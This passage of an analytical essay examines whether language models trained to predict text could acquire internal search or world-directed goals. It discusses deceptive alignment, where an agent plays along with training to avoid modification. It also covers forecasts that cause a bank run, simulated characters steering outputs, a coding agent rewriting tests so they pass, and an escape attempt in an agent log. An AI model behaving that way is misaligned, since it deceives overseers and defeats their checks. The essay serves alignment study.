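A search that accepts any target could accept a harmful one. In the chess predictor, changing the sign of one number would make the network predict the moves of a player trying to lose instead of one trying to win. The network would still have no preference about the world, because it would still score moves as the player's moves. To turn it into a world-directed optimizer, someone would also have to make it score its own outputs by their effects, which requires a model of those effects. A network trained only on chess has no such model, but a language model that has learned from text how people respond to requests, threats and flattery may have most of one.

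The change could also be made outside the network. An ordinary program could use a predictor to forecast the likely result of sending each of ten emails, then send the one with the result its owner likes best. The predictor would be unchanged and its forecasts could be honest, but the combined system would choose outputs for their effects on the world.

Somebody who knows what to ask for could get a dangerous agent even if random sampling would almost never produce one. Only one of the 10^500 positions on porby's imagined switch selects DevilBot. But with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are more than 10^500 different texts 107 tokens long, so a paragraph is long enough to pick out any position on the switch. porby acknowledges that the definition doesn't limit how easy it may be to specify a dangerous agent, and expects that somebody could build a goal agnostic system that was extremely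 dangerous to use.

porby's case for such systems is that someone has to make them do harm, whereas a strong optimizer with a badly chosen goal does harm by default. porby also thinks companies will have reasons of their own to avoid hard optimization, since a system that exploits every gap in its instructions is often useless as well as dangerous. Even so, porby says people should treat the core capabilities of a strong goal agnostic system as riskier than nuclear weapons.

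A commenter on the *FAQ* adds that a system without preferences has no preference against disasters. It might be superhuman at inventing new technology but only slightly better than people at checking what the technology will do. If nobody asks it to check carefully, it has no reason of its own to do so. porby agrees that this could happen but calls it accidental misuse, because the people in charge would have failed to make the system hesitate before doing anything irreversible.

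### Steering without search

The independence runs the other way too, so a network can steer the world without containing a search. Barnett's example is a spacecraft that has learned to land by reinforcement learning. In training, the landing pad always lies between two flags and is always red. The craft learns to respond to the colour, and ends up with three rules:

| Where the red ground is | Left thruster | Right thruster |
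|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

The craft then arrives at a site with a blue landing pad and a crater painted red, and it flies competently into the crater. It never compared any options and contains no score for red ground, so it has no internal search and isn't a mesa-optimizer. But if wind pushes it off course, the rules bring it back towards the red ground, so the craft and its surroundings form an optimizing system in Flint's sense.

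Some readers doubted that rules like these could make a system capable enough to be dangerous. One asked why humans evolved to search over actions if bundles of reflexes would have worked as well. Hubinger also thinks robust capabilities probably need optimization, though he is uncertain. Barnett replies that the rules could call powerful subroutines, such as one that finds the fastest route to Paris. The route search might work perfectly while the rule that called it caused the harm, so someone who examined only the search's objective would miss the problem.

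*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* includes a similar caveat. It argues that training disfavours search, but leaves open whether training favours control, including control at several levels, or other goal-directed behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) studies systems that competently pursue the wrong goal. Unlike Hubinger and colleagues, it doesn't assume that these systems have a particular internal structure. One proposal in the discussion of *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* would redefine a mesa-optimizer as any network whose behaviour we can usefully interpret as goal-directed, whether or not it searches. That would cover the spacecraft, but it would bring back the problem of invented preferences.

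A system can fail all three definitions and still do serious damage. A script that deletes a hospital's records when a certain name appears has no search and no objective. It does nothing if someone restores the files, so it isn't an optimizing system either. We might also hesitate to say that it has a preference.

On its own, the spacecraft isn't an agent by the definition that Kenton and colleagues propose, because it doesn't adapt. If someone swaps its thrusters, it keeps following the same rules and flies away from the red ground. Kenton and colleagues accept this result for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because their weights no longer change after training, and for thermostats, which don't adapt if the heater starts to cool the room. They think such systems get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, so the test should often include that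 process.

The spacecraft and the chess predictor differ once we include training. If the thrusters had been reversed from the start, training would have produced the opposite rules, because the craft's actions decided whether it earned its reward. If something different were going to happen to the chess predictor's outputs after training, the recorded games would still be the same, so training would produce the same network.

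## Could training turn an internal optimizer towards the world?

Several networks could predict the recorded games equally well, and some of them might behave differently once their outputs have effects. So we also have to ask which of them training is likely to produce.

### What later tokens can reward

For a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the total penalty is

L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ; θ),

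where θ stands for the network's weights. Each term compares a prediction with a token that somebody has already written.

Suppose every training text has two tokens. In 60% of the texts, the first token is "a" and the second is a coin flip. In the other 40%, the first is "b" and the second is always the same. A network that was optimizing for an easy second prediction would therefore favour "b" as the first token. The table compares a network that gives "a" its true probability of 60% with one that gives it only 10%.

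| Average penalty | "a" gets 60% | "a" gets 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded text, first token | 0.67 | 1.42 |
| Recorded text, second token | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Recorded text, total | 1.09 | 1.84 |
| Network's own samples, total | 1.09 | 0.39 |

On recorded text, the distortion makes the first prediction worse and doesn't improve the second, because 60% of the texts still begin with "a". In the last row, the training is different: the network samples the first token itself, and the feedback covers both penalties. Distortion then lowers the total penalty, and a network that always wrote "b" would bring it to zero.

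porby concludes in *FAQ* that "there's no positive signal from later in the sequence" to make up for a distorted prediction. That is right about the network's outputs, but it isn't true of its internal activity. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* shows why by imagining a separate copy of the weights, θᵢ, at each position. If ℓⱼ is the penalty for the prediction at position j, the full gradient is

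∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ.

The terms where j equals i improve each position's own prediction. The terms where j is greater than i work through attention and adjust the computation at an earlier position to reduce a later penalty. A text with 64 predictions has 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second, but these counts don't measure how large the terms are. No term runs from a prediction through the next token to a later penalty, because the next input is the recorded token whatever the network predicted.

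Later penalties can still make a current prediction slightly worse, because a network has limited capacity and preparing for later positions uses some of it. When Wu and colleagues removed the need for a GPT-2 network to prepare for later positions, its average penalty fell from 3.28 to 3.26. Training doesn't reward this loss of accuracy, which is a side effect of the preparation.

The value of preparation varies a lot. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, researchers trained tiny transformers on children's stories and blocked the training signals from later penalties to earlier positions. The average penalty rose from 2.53 to 3.29, roughly like going from 13 equally likely choices for each token to 27. But probes could still read parts of speech from the networks about as well as before, so simple grammar hardly suffered.

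The study that ran the experiments on children's stories also analyzes shared weights as another source of learning. Every position uses the same weights, so a computation that training builds for one position also runs at all the others. The researchers measured this effect in a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, where some squares have no bearing on which moves are legal next. The penalty on the next move did not measurably help the network represent those squares, but penalties on later moves and shared weights both did.

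Something similar could happen with goals. If a network has learned to model a thief in crime stories, part of that computation may also run while it processes a weather report. Training would discourage this only if the thief's goal changed the predicted weather.

### A preference in the wrong game

porby's main argument that training removes stray preferences starts with a predictor trained on the games of two players. One plays ordinary chess and the other plays antichess, where the aim is to lose all your pieces. If the antichess player's preference leaks into an ordinary game, the prediction gets worse and gradient descent weakens the leak. In an antichess game the same preference improves the prediction, so training strengthens it there. Each preference ends up tied to its own context.

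porby argues that, across a broad enough range of text, an unconditional preference could spoil predictions in an enormous number of ways. porby puts the chance of such a preference developing step by step within the training data at "effectively zero".

When a network lets antichess predictions leak into ordinary games, the training penalty shrinks faster than the leak does. Suppose that in some position the ordinary player makes a sound move 80% of the time and otherwise gives away a piece, while the antichess player makes the sound move 1% of the time. A network that mixes 10% of the antichess prediction into its prediction for an ordinary game gives the sound move a probability of 72.1%, and its average penalty rises by 0.017. If it mixes in only 1%, the penalty rises by 0.0002, which is almost 90 times less.

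The argument is therefore strong against preferences that noticeably change predictions and much weaker against those that change them only slightly, although even slightly worse predictions can add up to a steady push against a preference over billions of tokens. The argument doesn't apply to a preference that never changes a prediction during training.

### Objectives that training can't tell apart

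Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a button and a lamp. In training, pressing the button always turns on the lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light therefore behave identically. Training selects systems by their outputs, so it can't distinguish between the two. The difference appears only when someone disconnects the button.

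A predictor could similarly have either of two objectives. One is to give the probability of the next token as the text stands. The other is to make its predictions and the next token agree by any available means. On recorded text, the only way to do this is to predict accurately, so both objectives lead to the same outputs on every training example. After deployment, a prediction may influence what comes next, and a network with the second objective would have a reason to bring about whatever is easiest to predict.

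To pursue the second objective, the network also has to represent the effects of its own outputs. Such a representation might help the network predict texts about AI, but using it to choose outputs brings no benefit in training.

Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour substitute objectives, or proxies, when these save computation. Evolution gave people a dislike of pain, for example. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. For a predictor, that argument seems to make the world-directed objective less likely, because it takes more computation. A simpler proxy would be something like counting captured pieces instead of estimating who will win. The predictions would sometimes be wrong, but the objective would still be about the game in the text.

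Training doesn't directly constrain what a network does with inputs unlike its training data, so its behavior on them is harder to reason about. porby expects the output to become noisier the further an input is from the training data, with "islands" where the network behaves like one kind of agent or another. porby sees no reason for the islands to share a goal, unless a single hidden optimizer produces them all. But the islands could be dangerous without a shared goal, because a network that acts as a competent agent on even one unusual input could do a lot of harm.

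### Playing along with training

An internal optimizer could have a reason to predict well even if prediction isn't its objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and illustrate it with an agent on a grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and the developers can modify it after each of the first two runs but not after that. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its objective and it never reaches B again. If it goes to A on the first two runs, they don't change its objective and it reaches B on the remaining three.

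"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system needs an objective that extends across changes to its weights. It has to know that training is selecting it for some objective, and roughly what that objective is. It also has to expect the threat of modification to end.

A language model might well acquire the knowledge, because its training text describes how developers train and then release language models. The long-term objective is harder to explain. Hubinger and colleagues think one is most plausible when the training task requires it, for instance because actions in one episode have lasting effects on the next. In prediction training, however, the network's output on one text doesn't affect which text comes next.

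If a network did get into this state, training might not get it out. Its outputs would already have low training loss, so gradient descent would do little to change the objective behind them.

In *FAQ*, porby sets out the most probable route to a deceptive predictor:

1. Training finds that a very good way to predict is to use a mesa-optimizer whose target is trivially easy to change.
2. Further training strengthens this optimizer until a huge share of all predictions depend on it.
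3. It becomes capable enough to recognise that it is in training, but doesn't yet use that ability.
4. Its target switches from prediction to something else, with accurate prediction during training as a means to that end. The switch happens too quickly for gradient descent to push back gradually.

porby strongly doubts three things about this story. One is that training would converge on such an optimizer at all. The evidence so far is on porby's side, though it is thin. Llama-70B uses the same attention heads to pick out fruit and vehicles but apparently not rhymes, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has its own shortcuts for addition. That looks more like many separate mechanisms than one optimizer behind most predictions.

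porby also doubts that the target could change fast enough. A small edit can sometimes redirect a network, as it did with Bush's game-playing agent, but finding that edit took further training that rewarded the new task. Prediction training offers no reward for getting partway to a hidden goal.

Finally, porby doubts that the altered optimizer would still predict as well as the original, since its job would be more complicated. This seems the weakest of the three doubts. If the network rarely had to do any computation for its hidden goal, its predictions might worsen as little as they do with the 1% leak, and gradient descent would push back only weakly. But gradient descent wouldn't push towards the hidden goal either, so the change would have to arise by chance or as a side effect of something useful.

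### Can we count the possible goals?

Some people think deception is likely because so many goals would lead to it. Hubinger and colleagues gave an early version of this argument in 2019, reasoning that many objectives are indistinguishable from the intended one in training, so most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will have the wrong objective. Joe Carlsmith developed the argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He argued that many long-term goals could give an AI a reason to behave as intended during training, so training might well arrive at one of them. Carlsmith was mainly concerned with goal-directed systems whose training goes beyond prediction.

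Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that, by the same reasoning, neural networks shouldn't be able to generalise. Suppose a network learns the answers to ten yes-or-no questions and then faces ten new ones. All 1,024 ways of answering the new questions are consistent with the training data, but only one is completely right. If training picked among them at random, the network would almost always fail. Real networks often succeed, so counting the possibilities is evidently a poor way to predict which one training will find.

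A defender could count settings of the weights instead of patterns of answers. Simple patterns may correspond to many more settings, which would explain why networks generalise. But then counting the possible goals is not enough, because we would also need to know how many settings produce each goal. porby accepts that dangerous utility functions would outnumber safe ones in a uniform draw but denies that training draws uniformly.

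The argument has a more basic problem when applied to predictors, which may not have a goal in the world. It only concerns which goal a system is likely to have if it already has one.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor can affect the world without any hidden goal if people act on its forecasts. Suppose a newspaper publishes a network's estimate of the chance of a bank run. If the estimate is below one half, customers stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. Otherwise, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 95%.

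A forecast of 0.05 is accurate, because publishing it makes the chance 5%. Its expected penalty is

−(0.05 log 0.05 + 0.95 log 0.95) ≈ 0.199.

A forecast of 0.95 is also accurate and has the same expected penalty. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either forecast, although the bank probably survives after one and probably fails after the other.

The tie depends on the numbers being symmetrical. If the higher forecast made a run 99% likely, an accurate forecast of 0.99 would have an expected penalty of only 0.056. A forecaster that accounted for its own influence would score better by causing the run.

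Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study this kind of influence in general. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after publication. In their own bank example, publishing a probability p makes the chance of a run

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is none of these. It is about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely and has an expected penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.33 for an accurate forecast of 10% or 90%. A forecaster that minimized its penalty in full knowledge of its influence would both cause a run and exaggerate the danger.

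Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that standard scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this for yes-or-no questions.

Ordinary prediction training doesn't produce that incentive, because it treats each recorded outcome as fixed. Suppose the developers publish a forecast, record what happens and retrain the network on the result. In the newspaper example, if the first forecast is 30%, runs will happen 5% of the time and retraining will move the forecast towards 5%. If the first forecast is 70%, retraining will move it towards 95%. In the smooth version, a forecast slightly below 60% drifts down to 10%, and one slightly above 60% drifts up to 90%.

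Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, repeated gradient descent of this kind leads to an accurate forecast. They think this way of training could be safer, because the network doesn't choose among the accurate forecasts for any purpose. That won't help the bank if the first forecast happened to be 0.7. Developers could also bring the incentive back by accident if they tried several ways of training and kept whichever scored best in live use, because this would select for forecasters that cause predictable events.

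porby accepts that predictions about things the predictor will influence can leave it some freedom. But the prompt usually narrows the options, and porby thinks a predictor would seek out harmful self-fulfilling predictions only if something had already bent it in that direction. The bank example doesn't need anything like that, because an innocent first guess can be enough.

In a more extreme case, a model believes it is predicting its own output. Almost any output is then a valid prediction, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out. A model might recognise its own writing because some things are easier to check than to produce. For instance, a model can easily check the claimed factors of a very large number, but may have no way of finding them itself.

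The model could respond by continuing the text as if it had appeared on the internet, or by treating whatever it would write next as the right answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes this mostly as a problem of usefulness, which developers will have to solve anyway. It argues that a model that starts to take account of how its predictions affect the world would be substantially worse, because developers may have no commercial reason to fix that.

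### Reasoners inside the prediction

A predictor might also model somebody who has their own reasons to influence its output. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of a company run by asking a model to simulate an interview with Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might notice that somebody is using his answers to run a company, conclude that he is in a simulation, and answer with that in mind. The preference behind his answers would belong to a character, but it would be about the real world and could affect that world through the network's text.

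The influence could also come from an outside AI that runs many simulations of the situations the predictor faces. If the predictor concluded that it was probably in one of them, it might predict whatever the simulations were set up to show.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, explores a more extreme possibility in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016). He considers an ideal predictor that weighs every program that could have produced its data. Some of those programs contain universes with intelligent inhabitants. The inhabitants might work out that someone relies on their output, make accurate predictions for a long time, and then give a false one when it matters.

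A transformer has much less room for this. porby illustrates the contrast with a story in which the input falls through a portal into a simulated kingdom, where a hero spends years on a quest and sends back a scroll with 50,257 runes, one for each token in the vocabulary. A world that large has room for many goals unrelated to prediction. porby argues that training an ordinary network will probably remove anything irrelevant, because prediction could use the space. Looped transformers have more room for computation between input and output, and so would models that pass unreadable internal states from one token to the next.

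### Reasoning in writing

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, some of the search takes place in the rollout. In a chess game, it might write that a knight move loses a bishop and a queen move holds the position, so it will move the queen. In a standard transformer, any reasoning too long for one forward pass has to go through the tokens the model writes, though not necessarily in a form people can understand.

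This makes some experiments much easier. A researcher can edit the sentence about the queen move so that the move loses a rook, let the model continue, and see whether it picks a different move. If it doesn't, the written comparison probably didn't determine the answer. Written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition did.

A network trained only to predict can also write out the steps of a search, because people do so in textbooks, forum posts and game commentaries, and it will reproduce their mistakes.

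### Rewards for outcomes

Many developers now train models to reason by rewarding correct answers. The model samples a whole text y, which receives a reward R, and training follows the gradient

∇J = E[R × Σ ∇ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)],

where E is an average over texts that the model itself writes. Each token now shares in the credit for whatever the full text achieves. If an early token leads to a high reward much later, training makes that token more likely.

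Suppose 70% of the people in the training text guess the answer to a type of problem and are right 10% of the time. The other 30% do the algebra and are right 60% of the time. Prediction training teaches the network to guess 70% of the time. If reinforcement learning then gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer, guessing earns 0.1 on average and algebra earns 0.6, so the training pushes the network towards doing the algebra every time.

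If the task takes place on a live computer, training can likewise reinforce tokens that change the computer. The model can then learn to choose its outputs using what it has already learned about their effects, which prediction training never encouraged. It doesn't need to develop a hidden goal first, because training directly rewards outputs that have the right effects.

porby points out that reinforcement learning could in principle use a reward that gives much the same gradients as prediction. What matters is how closely the reward constrains the behaviour. One of porby's examples is a simulated two-legged robot that earns 100 points if it ever gets 100 units from its starting point. It might flop along like a fish, or exploit a bug that launches it sideways at Mach 7. A reward that also checks every movement against recordings of people walking leaves far less freedom.

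Milder further training can also make a preference less conditional. A pure predictor gives helpful answers when the text calls for a helpful character. porby suggests training a model to be an assistant may build in that character's values, so that they no longer depend on the prompt. The change seems incomplete, because jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's training) are still possible.

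In 2023, porby thought that rewarding distant outcomes increased the risk. Training a network from scratch this way usually fails, but a network that can already predict well is much more likely to do something that gets rewarded by chance. porby suspected that such training would make models useless before it made them dangerous. Developers have since used outcome rewards to train more capable reasoning models, so there is now less reason to expect that models would become useless first.

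Because of this history, the behavior of today's AI agents is weak evidence about pure predictors. Suppose a coding agent is asked to make a program pass its tests, and it rewrites the tests instead. The agent may have learned during reinforcement learning that this earns a reward. It also has tools, a prompt that gives it a goal, and software that keeps running it until the task is finished. Prediction training may have taught it only that programmers sometimes cheat. Good behavior is equally weak evidence, since the developers probably trained the agent to behave well.

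Testing a network before any of this further training would remove some of these complications, but its training text may include more and more writing by and about AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes an early sign of this in a version of GPT-3.5, which ended its continuation of an article about the future of AI with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." If a newer predictor continues an AI agent's log with an attempt to escape, it may be predicting what such an agent would do, with no preference about whether the attempt succeeds.
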